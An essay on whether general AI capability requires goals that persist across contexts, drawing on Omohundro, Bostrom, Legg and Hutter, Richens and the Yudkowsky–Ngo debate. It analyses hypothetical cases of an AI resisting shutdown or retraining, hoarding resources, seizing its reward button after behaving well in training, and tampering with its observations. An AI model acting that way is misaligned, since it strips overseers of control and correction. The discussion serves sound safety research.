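# Whether general capability requires goals that generalize across contexts

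## The question and the terms it needs

Goal generalization is the extent to which an artificial intelligence (AI) system's objectives in one kind of situation also guide it in others. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about how far it follows from general capability. Some argue that a system able to plan well in unfamiliar domains must keep its objectives across them, and so will pursue useful subgoals, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation, wherever it works. Others reply that a system can have general reasoning skill while its objectives remain specific to the task it is doing.

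On Monday, a user asks an assistant to book a trip from Paris to Vienna within a fixed budget. The airline cancels the flight, and the assistant finds a night train instead. On Tuesday, an engineer gives the same assistant a program that crashes. It reads the code, guesses the cause, finds the guess wrong and makes another. It does both jobs well. The question is what goal, if any, it must have on both days to do so.

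An AI assistant that books a ticket on Monday and writes a program on Tuesday may have a separate goal for each task, with no further aim behind them. Or it may pursue one goal through both tasks, such as its users' approval. Watching it do good work won't show which is true, because the assistant would do good work in either case. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI is likely to be lethal, make a similar point in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, on the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They note that many different sets of drives can lead a system to paint a barn red during training, and that its behaviour in other environments depends on which set it has.

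### Goals in the behaviorist sense

General capability is competence at many kinds of task, including kinds the system was not trained on. A context is a kind of situation a system can be in, such as a task, a setting or a conversation. For example, a booking on Monday and a repair on Tuesday are two contexts.

"Want" is the harder word to define, since nobody knows whether software has anything like desires. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares (2023) avoids the problem by defining it in terms of behavior alone. A system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it causes that outcome from a wide array of starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles. He writes that we would not ordinarily say a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself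 in, whatever was going on inside it. Yudkowsky and Soares keep this usage in *Learning to Want*, another page of the companion site, where they use "wanting" to mean reliably steering the world toward certain outcomes, without making any claim about human-style feelings.

By this standard, the assistant has a goal on Monday. If the flight is cancelled, it finds a train, and if the train is cancelled too, it will presumably look for a bus. Soares stresses that the standard can be met to different degrees. Even a chess program meets it in part, because it steers the board toward checkmate however the opponent moves.

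The chess program's "wide array of starting points" consists entirely of chess positions. The program persistently pursues checkmate within that context and pursues nothing outside it. So a system can have a strong goal in the behaviorist sense without that goal extending to any other context. The definition leaves open how wide the array must be, and this is what the two sides dispute.

### Final goals and convergent subgoals

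A final goal is an outcome that an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal, or subgoal, is one the agent pursues because it helps with something else. If the trip to Vienna is the assistant's final goal on Monday, logging in to the railway's website is a subgoal, and the assistant will drop it if phoning works better.

A convergent subgoal is one that raises the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, "unless explicitly counteracted". The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the claim its standard form, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis holds that convergent subgoals exist and that many intelligent agents will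 therefore probably pursue them.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a short talk on the paper, gives the example of a robot that only plays chess. Omohundro argues that the robot cannot play chess when it is switched off, so it will rate any action that lets someone switch it off very low and will act to prevent that. It will also try to get more space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal, including chess. The argument does not assume that the robot wishes to survive or be rich, and it applies however engineers built the robot, as long as the robot takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal.

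The argument does depend on how far into the future the goal extends. Bostrom introduces self-preservation by supposing that the agent has a final goal "that extends some way into the future". The goal of Monday's booking extends a few days. If there might be a rail strike on Thursday, the assistant has a reason to be running then so that it can rebook, but that reason ends once the traveller is home. The chess robot always has a reason to keep running, because Omohundro imagines it with a goal of playing chess forever.

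Bostrom's thesis is about what agents with a wide range of possible goals have in common. It leaves open whether any single agent keeps the same final goal from one situation to the next. So does his other thesis, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom counts some very strange preferences as compatible with intelligence. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is completely indifferent to pains that will fall on a Tuesday until the day arrives. Bostrom says such a man could still be flawless at prediction and planning. Patchy motivation is therefore logically possible in a capable planner, but Bostrom is careful to say that his thesis covers only logical possibility, so it doesn't show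 that training is likely to produce such motivation.

### Three readings of "goals generalize"

The phrase "goals generalize" can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence. The first is skill transfer, where skill at pursuing goals carries over to new contexts. The second is subgoal recurrence, where the same subgoals turn up in many contexts under different final goals. The third is that the system has a cross-context goal, which is one final goal that steers its behaviour in every kind of situation. A goal that steers behaviour only in some kinds of situation is context-bound.

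Skill transfer is the least contentious. The assistant checks a plan against its constraints, notices when a step fails and looks for another route, and these habits work equally well for timetables and code. In a written conversation with Ngo in September 2021, Yudkowsky compared this to driving. He said it is very hard to build a system that drives red cars but is nowhere near being able to drive blue ones, because the two problems have too much in common. The analogy is about ability. Refusal is a matter of motivation, and in the same passage Yudkowsky allows that one could ask for a system that can drive red cars but refuses to drive blue ones.

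Skill can transfer without any convergent subgoals appearing. Suppose the assistant receives both jobs as single questions. In one, it reads forty itineraries and names the cheapest that fits the traveller's dates. In the other, it reads a page of code and names the faulty line. Its skills in comparison and diagnosis carry over between the jobs, but because each job ends when the assistant answers, neither gives it any use for more money, more access or more time running.

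On longer jobs, however, an assistant may pursue similar subgoals even when each of its final goals is confined to one context. To book a complicated trip on Monday, it may seek access to the user's payment account, extra time to compare fares, and a guarantee that it will keep running until the railway confirms the seats. To repair a large program on Tuesday, it may seek permission to alter the code, extra computing time, and a guarantee that it will keep running until the tests pass. These subgoals are nearly the same, but each day's task is enough to explain that day's subgoals, so the assistant needs no goal that spans both.

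The assistant can be described as having one goal on both days, to finish whatever task it has, but "the task" refers to a trip on Monday and a program on Tuesday. An assistant that cares only about the task in front of it has no reason on Monday to prepare for Tuesday. An assistant that wants to complete as many tasks as possible this year, however, would accept a slightly worse booking on Monday if that left it better placed for a large repair on Tuesday. Willingness to make that kind of trade is a good sign of a cross-context goal, and a better one than uniform behaviour, since one goal can require quite different conduct in different places.

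Bostrom gives an extreme version of this last point. An agent whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi may cooperate with people as long as cooperation yields the most decimals. If it comes to expect more decimals from destroying humanity, its conduct changes at once, although its goal has not changed. Good behaviour in one context and bad behaviour in another might therefore come from two context-bound goals or from a single cross-context goal whose best means have changed.

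A system with several goals is under some pressure to combine them into one. In his talk, Omohundro asks what happens if we want the chess robot to play checkers too. Before acting, it has to decide which game to play and how to weigh one against the other. He proposes that it will settle such conflicts with a utility function, which scores outcomes on a single numerical scale. The travel and software assistant faces this problem if both jobs arrive at once and it has computing time for only one. But its operator could decide instead, by putting the jobs in a queue. The weighing would then happen outside the assistant, and each job could keep its own goal.

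### Why the difference matters

Recurring subgoals differ in practice from a cross-context goal when a task ends. Suppose each job gives the assistant a reason to obtain one extra resource, such as a password or a block of computing time. If its final goals are context-bound, it has no further use for Monday's password once the traveller is home, so it has no reason to keep it for Tuesday's job. After a hundred jobs it is still pursuing one resource at a time. If it has a cross-context goal, the password may be useful later, so it has a reason to keep it. After a hundred jobs it could hold a hundred resources, or more, since some of what it keeps will help it get others. Passwords can also accumulate because nobody cancels them, which is dangerous in its own way, but in that case the assistant isn't trying to accumulate them.

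A cross-context goal also gives the assistant a reason to care what its developers do between jobs. Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. His argument covers only final goals, since any sensible agent revises its subgoals as it learns. An assistant whose goal spans the week therefore has a reason on Monday night to resist retraining that would replace that goal. An assistant whose only goal was to arrange the trip to Vienna has no goal left to protect once it has done so.

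Context-bound goals can still be unsafe, because a task that looks small may never end. Bostrom describes an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use more resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, then check again, with ever smaller gains in certainty. If acquiring resources has no downside for the agent and it has no better use for its time, it never stops. The travel assistant could in principle keep confirming the same reservation. Recurring subgoals expire with the task only if the task has a real end, or if further effort has enough of a downside for the system that stopping becomes the better choice.

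### A short history of the dispute

After Omohundro and Bostrom, the argument turned to which systems the convergence claim covers. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed that general intelligence could take the form of many services, each performing a task of limited scope and duration, with no need for an agent with open-ended goals. In the 2021 conversation, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, suggested that people might build systems much better than humans at understanding the world and yet much less "agentic". Yudkowsky replied that strong problem-solving draws on the same deep patterns in mathematics, in science and in the pursuit of power. Soares went further in his 2023 post and called success at long tasks and wanting-like behaviour more or less the same fact. A later reviewer replied below the post that a system might want to complete a long task without that want leading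 it to turn on its operators in unfamiliar situations. Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case for a general audience in the 2025 book. According to the summary in *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, its third chapter links rising intelligence to AIs that pursue their own ends. Within weeks, *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a reply on a theoretical computer science blog, questioned whether we should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences. Until then the dispute had relied mostly on thought experiments and analogies with human evolution. In 2025 and 2026 researchers began to measure the preferences of language models directly, by repeatedly making a model choose between two described outcomes. They also began to check whether the choices are consistent with one another, whether they survive a change of context, and whether they predict what the model does when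 it acts.

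## Definitions of general intelligence and the goals inside them

Many researchers define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Those goals could be the system's own or supplied by somebody else, so the definition doesn't imply that a generally intelligent system has goals of its own, or that it pursues them in every context where it is intelligent. The travel assistant achieves a goal when it gets its user to Vienna, whether or not it wants anything beyond the booking.

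### Legg and Hutter's measure

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the best-known definition of this kind. Legg and Hutter condensed definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into one sentence, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments," and then turned it into a formula.

Legg and Hutter needed a way to inform an agent of its goal. An agent with a built-in goal has only that one, and explaining a goal in words requires an agent that already understands language, which is a lot to assume of a simple machine. They therefore chose the method people use to train animals. The environment sends the agent a number, the reward, that indicates how good its situation is, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Different environments reward different things, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle.

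An agent's score is its expected reward in each environment, multiplied by a weight for that environment and added up over all of them:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and returns a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and returns a probability for each possible next observation and reward.
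- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence.

Each extra bit in an environment's program halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score however well it plays, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue fails in nearly every other environment.

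Suppose there are only two environments, A and B, which look the same and each have a left button and a right button. The left button gives reward in A, and the right button gives reward in B. The reward is 1/2 on the first press, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on, so an agent that always presses the rewarding button collects 1 in total. Suppose also that the shortest program for A has 3 bits and the shortest for B has 4 (real ones would be far longer). The weights are then 1/8 and 1/16.

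| Agent | Reward in A | Reward in B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 1 | 0 | 1/8 ≈ 0.125 |
| Always presses right | 0 | 1 | 1/16 ≈ 0.063 |
| Presses left once, then keeps to the button that pays | 1 | 1/2 | 5/32 ≈ 0.156 |
| Presses right once, then keeps to the button that does not pay | 0 | 1/2 | 1/32 ≈ 0.031 |

The agent that keeps to the rewarded button gets the highest possible score here. It presses left throughout in A and right from the second press onward in B, so neither button is its goal in both places. The agent at the bottom of the table is just as good at finding out which button is rewarded, but it uses what it learns to avoid reward and gets the lowest possible score. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) makes the same point about the full measure. Scoring very low is just as hard as scoring very high, since reversing the rewards turns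 a reward minimizer into a reward maximizer. The score therefore depends on an agent's goal as well as its skill.

The weights are open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, and Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the ranking of agents can change with the choice of reference machine, the computer used to measure program length. In the toy case, always pressing right would beat always pressing left if B had the shorter program, but an agent that adapts gets the top score under any weights.

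### Every goal and one goal

A high score is evidence that a system can achieve any goal it is given. It doesn't follow that there is one goal the system pursues in every context. A Paris taxi driver can reach any address in the city when a passenger names it, but there need not be an address she drives to on every trip. Likewise, an assistant that could achieve any goal its user gave it, but pursued only that goal and only until the job was done, would have this general ability without pursuing any particular outcome in every context.

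The taxi driver does, however, want to earn the fare on every trip. An agent in Legg and Hutter's framework is arguably like her, because its task changes from one environment to the next but it always pursues reward. Legg and Hutter partly concede this. They write that the agent's goal is "in a sense" fixed, as an animal's goal may always be to get treats, but flexible in the broader sense that the trainer decides which trick earns the treat.

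Which description is right matters when the agent can get the reward without doing the task. The clearest case is AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which gets the highest possible score on the measure. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted by 2^(−K(μ)). It updates those weights as it observes more and takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI also treats the reward function as unknown, so it has to learn what earns reward in each environment. No computer could run AIXI, because no program can compute K.

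*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a scenario in which AIXI's programmers hold a button and press it whenever AIXI does something they like. AIXI will use its intelligence to take control of the button, since holding it yields more reward than pleasing the programmers. It may also behave well throughout training while planning to take the button after deployment. This is a cross-context goal in the full sense, because both behaving well during training and taking the button afterwards would serve it.

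The argument extends beyond AIXI to reinforcement-learning agents in general, meaning agents that choose their actions to maximize the reward they receive. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) recounts a thought experiment by Ring and Orseau in which such an agent has access to a "delusion box", a device that lets it alter its own observations so that it seems to receive the maximum reward of 1. Suppose the agent gives probability p to the box being real, and would otherwise earn an average reward of r, less than 1. Using the box is then worth at least p to the agent, while leaving it alone is worth at most rp + (1 − p). If r is 0.5, the agent prefers the box once p exceeds two thirds, and it can raise p by exploring.

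The reply is therefore right about reward maximizers, but an agent can plan as well as AIXI does and want something else. *Embedded Agency* describes a design that runs the predicted outcomes of each plan through an evaluator inside the agent. The current evaluator also scores plans that involve tampering with it, and gives them low scores. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function and proves that an optimal policy exists in each case. The prediction and search that make AIXI general thus work equally well for other goals. If the designers fixed the utility function for good, each of these agents would still have a single goal everywhere, but because of the designers' choice rather than the agent's generality.

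Legg and Hutter's measure cannot score these agents equally. In an environment where seizing the button yields the most reward, an agent that leaves the button alone scores lower. An agent that ignores reward does badly overall. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) shows that such an agent scores exactly 0 if environments can punish as well as reward and the reference machine is suitably symmetric. A very high score therefore implies that the system acts as a reward-seeker across environments, because Legg and Hutter chose reward as the way to communicate goals. A test that communicated goals differently would select for something else.

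### Goal-conditioned policies

A goal-conditioned policy is a rule for acting that takes the goal as an input. It is written π(a | h; ψ), where a is the next action, h is the history so far and ψ (psi) is the goal. For example, a satellite navigation unit finds a route to whatever address the driver enters, and it receives no reward for doing so.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use such policies as a minimal definition of a general agent. Their environments contain no reward signal. A goal is a state to reach next or eventually, a sequence of such states, or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal may be either to repair a machine or to find an engineer and report the fault. An agent qualifies if, for every goal in a large set, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have, so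 δ limits how far it can fall short of that best chance. Richens and colleagues assume only this competence and impose no axioms of rationality.

The definition doesn't rank one goal above another, so an agent can satisfy it without caring whether it is asked for a trip or a repair. One could still say that the agent has a single goal, to satisfy whatever request it holds. One way to test that description is to ask what the agent would do if it could rewrite the request. An agent that wanted only to hold a satisfied request would replace "get to Vienna" with "stay where you are", but an agent that takes its goal from the request would not, because the change would make it less likely to reach Vienna. Richens and colleagues measure success against the goal originally given, so rewriting it would count as failure. In their formal set-up, the agent can't rewrite the goal anyway, because the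 goal lies outside the environment.

The reply about the fare therefore applies to agents that maximize reward, but not to goal-conditioned policies in general. Some of these policies may still have goals of their own. For example, an assistant might carry out every request because it wanted its users' approval, and it would satisfy the definition as well as an assistant that wanted nothing.

### What the world-model theorem extracts

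Richens and colleagues prove that any agent that satisfies their definition for goals of more than one step must have learned a world model. A world model here is an approximation of the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent sees the current state in full, has at least two possible actions, and does not act at random.

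The proof recovers an agent's model of its environment from the choices the agent makes when given certain goals. Suppose a robot faces a stiff door that opens on 70% of attempts, and an experimenter wants to find that number from the robot's behaviour alone. The experimenter gives the robot the goal of trying the door ten times and committing to either "at most r" openings or "more than r" openings. The robot succeeds if the outcome it commits to occurs. The experimenter repeats this for each value of r from 0 to 10. A competent robot picks "more than r" while r is 6 or less, because that outcome is more likely, and switches to "at most r" when r reaches 7. From the switch at 7 out of 10, the experimenter can infer that the robot's policy contains the information that the door opens about 70% of the time. Repeating the procedure for every action and state recovers the whole model.

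If the true probability is P and the agent can handle goals of up to n steps, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.11 when n is 51 and about 0.05 when n is 201. Longer goals therefore require an agent to have a more accurate model, even if it often fails. Richens and colleagues prove, however, that an agent concerned only with the next state can be optimal even though its policy contains no recoverable information about these probabilities.

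Richens and colleagues ran their experiments on agents that did not meet the demanding definition of a general agent. They trained these agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, but the average error in the recovered model still shrank at about 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) notes that general agents do not perform uniformly well at all goals, so it studies guarantees for individual transitions between states instead of for the whole environment.

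The experimenter chooses the goals at the start, and the procedure produces a model of the world. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older methods. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a world model. Their own method derives the world model from a policy and its goals. The door test depends on the robot picking the more likely outcome. If the robot had its own strong preference for open doors, it would choose "more than r" too often and might no longer count as competent. The theorem's assumption thus rules out private goals that interfere much with the assigned ones, but the agent could still have private goals that lead it to cooperate, and the procedure would not detect them.

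The theorem supports the claim that skill transfers. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model can serve any well-defined objective, including ones the agent never encountered in training. An agent could also use such a model to work out that money or computing time would help with a given task, but it could know this without having a lasting reason to acquire them. The theorem also does not show that an agent uses its world model to plan. Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's policy encodes one.

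### Definitions that leave goals out

Other definitions of general intelligence don't mention the system's own goals. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. On this view, a system is more intelligent if it needs less built-in knowledge and less practice to become good at unfamiliar tasks. Morris and colleagues proposed their "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in 2023. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes it, the framework distinguishes depth (performance on specific tasks) from breadth (generality across tasks). Morris and colleagues treat autonomy, roughly how far a system works without human direction, separately from capability.

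Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They base their tests on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognitive abilities that psychologists developed from test results. The tests produce a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that this approach excludes autonomous agency, and that Hendrycks and colleagues do not state whether performing well when prompted is enough. If so, a system could reach 100% by answering each question as it arrives and doing nothing in between.

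Legg and Hutter had already objected to giving machines human intelligence tests, because a program could pass with separate routines for number sequences, shapes and verbal analogies and be close to useless at anything else. Their own measure avoids this by testing the agent in every computable environment, but it builds a goal into the test. They allow that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" with no objective, but they set the possibility aside because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would have no practical consequence. But when a user assigns the tasks, they can observe how well an assistant books trips, for example, without knowing whether it has any objective of its own.

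Systems that meet a definition of general intelligence may have goals even if the definition doesn't mention them. Similarly, a definition of a good driver need not mention eyesight, though nearly all good drivers can see. Perhaps a system must pursue objectives to learn new skills efficiently or to match an educated adult in every area. Finding out would require studying how such systems work, because a definition can't settle the question.

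### Whether the case for AI risk uses two notions of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think that some writers on AI risk have switched definitions of intelligence without noticing. They reconstruct the standard argument that AI poses a risk of human extinction from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon would grant both, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise concerns general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them. The second concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to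 a fixed goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

They then try to repair the argument by using "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence throughout. Go programs are already far better than people at reaching their goal, yet they threaten nobody. Müller and Cannon explain this with frames, where a frame is the set of things a system treats as relevant to its problem. A chess program's frame is the board. Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous because it steps outside that frame and considers its power supply and the people who might switch it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep deciding which battles are worth fighting. Once a system can widen its frame as the general does, they see no reason why it would not go on to consider whether its own goal is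 worth pursuing.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the difficulty with a vastly improved Go program. Writers on AI risk expect it to realize that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. This distinction looks arbitrary to Müller and Cannon. If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument, the orthogonality thesis becomes the problem, because people reflect on their goals and change them, and a superintelligence should be at least as capable of doing so. Müller and Cannon still accept that powerful instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

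The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argues that the case for risk requires only instrumental intelligence, because all reasoning serves some goal. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it would need a criterion for judging one goal better than another. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips has only that goal to judge by, so it would ask whether switching to preserving ecosystems would lead to more paperclips. Since the answer is usually no, it would keep its goal.

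There are exceptions, as in one of Häggström's examples, where a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers it 10^17 paperclips if it agrees. The paperclip maker switches because that results in more paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, use cases like this that depend on the agent's environment. Such cases count against a strong version of the thesis, on which nearly every goal can go with nearly every level of intelligence in any environment, but not against a weak version, on which each pairing is possible in some suitable environment.

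Häggström also answers the charge of arbitrariness. A Go program could consider the idea that killing all humans has negative utility, but if "utility" means winning at Go, the idea is false, and a very intelligent system is good at avoiding false beliefs. He admits that this argument would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and knowing them would compel it to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold, but he doesn't rule it out.

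*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a different argument against separating intelligence from values. It argues that evolved intelligence is full of values from the start, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may well be true of animals, but the argument would have to show that the same holds for an AI system whose developers choose its training tasks. Even if it does, an animal's needs for food, warmth and company are several values that matter at different times, not a single goal that governs everything.

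Häggström seems right that the line Müller and Cannon call arbitrary falls in a natural place, between asking what would serve a goal and asking whether the goal is worth serving. A system can get much better at the first without starting to do the second. But his paperclip maker starts with a single, stable final goal, and he explains only why the machine would keep that goal. He acknowledges that this is somewhat circular, since the possibility of such goals is part of the theory he is defending. The improved Go program also starts with a goal that already extends to power supplies and banks. A different program could learn everything about banks and still have a goal that guides it only during a game. If it began to reflect between games, it would have no goal at that moment to use as Häggström's criterion.

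## The argument that solving new problems requires pursuing an objective

Definitions can't show whether a generally capable system must have goals of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares argue instead from how a system gets good at unfamiliar problems. In the online material for the third chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they predict that AIs able to do sufficiently impressive things will tend to want things in the behaviorist sense. Soares made a stronger claim in his 2023 post, where he wrote that it would be a contradiction, "or at least an extreme surprise", for an AI to begin succeeding at long tasks without also beginning to want things in this sense.

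Yudkowsky made parts of the argument in his 2021 conversation with Ngo. He later asked readers not to present any one part as his main idea, because what he says in such conversations depends on which step the other person doubts.

### From memorized turns to a map

*The Road to Wanting*, a supplement to chapter 3 on the book's companion site, starts with a simple machine, a thermostat that keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F in most weather. Yudkowsky and Soares count this as a faint version of wanting. But a thermostat can't predict what the heater will do or notice that something has gone wrong. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it keeps running the heater.

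Some animals are barely more flexible. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp drag a cricket to the entrance of her burrow, leave it there and go in to check for problems. While she was inside, Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away. The wasp dragged it back and checked the burrow again, and Fabre reported that he could repeat this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp seemed to catch on after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight inside. Yudkowsky and Soares say this second wasp behaves as though she could learn from failure and find another way to the same end, but they admit that she may only have been following a slightly less rigid set of rules.

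Yudkowsky and Soares's clearest example compares a driver who memorizes routes as lists of turns, such as "sharp left at the gas station", with one who learns the street map and can work out a route between any two points on it. In a town with 100 addresses, the first driver would need 9,900 lists to cover every trip between two addresses. A new address would require 200 more lists, but the second driver would only have to add one place to her map. In their terms, the second driver has a model of the world, a search for plans and a way to evaluate outcomes. They think evolution produced these abilities gradually, because even a little planning helps an animal survive.

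Yudkowsky made a similar point about books of regulations in a discussion with Ngo. Reality is complicated, so even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour. A rule book that worked as well as a planner would need an unmanageable number of rules of the form "if you observe this, do that".

### The argument in six steps

Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares sets the argument out as a numbered list, but it can take this form:

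1. In a new domain, a system has no stored answers to look up.
2. Without stored answers, it can succeed only by searching through possible plans and predicting where they lead.
3. A search needs a way to score outcomes, or no plan would count as better than any other.
4. The world keeps upsetting plans, so a system can finish long tasks only if it returns to the same target after each surprise.
5. Training that produces this skill produces a system that pursues targets generally, not a separate routine for each task.
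6. The objective therefore travels with the skill into new contexts.

Premises 1 to 3 support only skill transfer. The travel assistant could search timetables on Monday and lines of code on Tuesday, and score the results by a different standard each day. Premise 4 implies that it has a goal in the behaviorist sense, but only while a task lasts. If both tasks are long, these temporary goals are enough for similar subgoals to recur.

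A cross-context goal has to come from premise 5. The conclusion follows only if "pursues targets generally" means that the system pursues the same target in every context, not just that it can pursue whatever target someone gives it.

### Theorem provers and the missing threshold

Yudkowsky defended the early premises by pointing out that skills can apply far outside the domains they developed in. He reminded Ngo of an old debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who had expected AI to need separate training in many domains. Yudkowsky had argued that people can design cars even though they have no "Car Design Cortex" to match their visual cortex.

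Ngo suggested that an AI could solve scientific problems with very little awareness of itself. Yudkowsky replied by returning to his comparison of red and blue cars. Even if a system never needed to drive a blue car, he said, its skills would be extremely close to those it would need if its reasoning ever led it to drive one. He added that if blue cars are dangerous, the system's builders are taking a dangerous risk. The comparison supports only the claim that skills transfer, because it gives no reason why the system would start driving blue cars.

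Ngo objected with the example of an AI that learns to prove mathematical theorems, perhaps because a second program keeps setting it new ones. Its search for proofs would never have to involve the real world, and Ngo thought it could become far better at proving theorems than any human without having goals about real-world outcomes. Premises 1 to 3 would then all be true of a system that aimed only to finish a proof.

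Yudkowsky replied that people who don't know what a skill requires will imagine that it is more separate from other skills than it is. He said that humans prove theorems by reusing their reasoning about stone handaxes and other humans, so a system that learned to prove theorems might also be good at making handaxes and manipulating people. Ngo answered that ignorance can also make people lump different abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be more likely to assume that any sentient creature must both see and hear.

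Yudkowsky also conceded that a "shallow mind" might be able to prove something like the ABC conjecture, a hard problem about whole numbers, if it memorized a vast number of simple proof patterns and searched very deeply. He wasn't sure this would work, but his model of intelligence did not rule it out. However, he knew of no theorem whose proof would stop other people from building a dangerous AI. He expected science to be riskier than formal proof because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments that distinguish between them, which involves choosing actions for their effects.

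If a superhuman theorem prover need not have real-world goals, the argument applies only to tasks above some level of difficulty or of some special kind. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased dialogue with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, makes it harder to tell which tasks those are. Wentworth imagines a list of every plan that might cure cancer. He argues that most plans that would work involve acquiring resources in ways that are bad for people, because specifying human values takes far more information than specifying the pursuit of a goal. An AI that only wrote plans for others to carry out would choose from the same list, so it would face the same problem.

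In a reply that appears to be his, Ngo replaces curing cancer in the argument with other tasks, including beating a grandmaster at chess, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, but it clearly fails for chess. Ngo is willing to suppose that it works for taking over the galaxy, so he asks what makes curing cancer more like that than like chess. Another commenter suggests that danger depends on how hard the task is and how closely it involves the real world. Ngo asks why danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level.

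Ngo also pointed out that a highly agentic AI would probably do undesirable things on almost any task, so its behaviour is poor evidence about how agentic the first AI able to do a given task will be. This seems right, and chess programs support it. They search through moves and score the results, as premises 2 and 3 require, but they don't try to seize resources.

### Who supplies the score

In a comment on Soares's post, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, challenged the step from scoring outcomes to wanting them. He agreed that more powerful AI systems are more likely to want things, but thought Soares had overstated the connection between wanting things and doing long tasks. If a system is good at answering "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?", Christiano's test is to ask it the same question about Y. If it answers just as well, it may simply be good at working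 out which actions lead to which results, without wanting X. A planner needs a way to score outcomes, but its user can supply one, as with a goal-conditioned policy.

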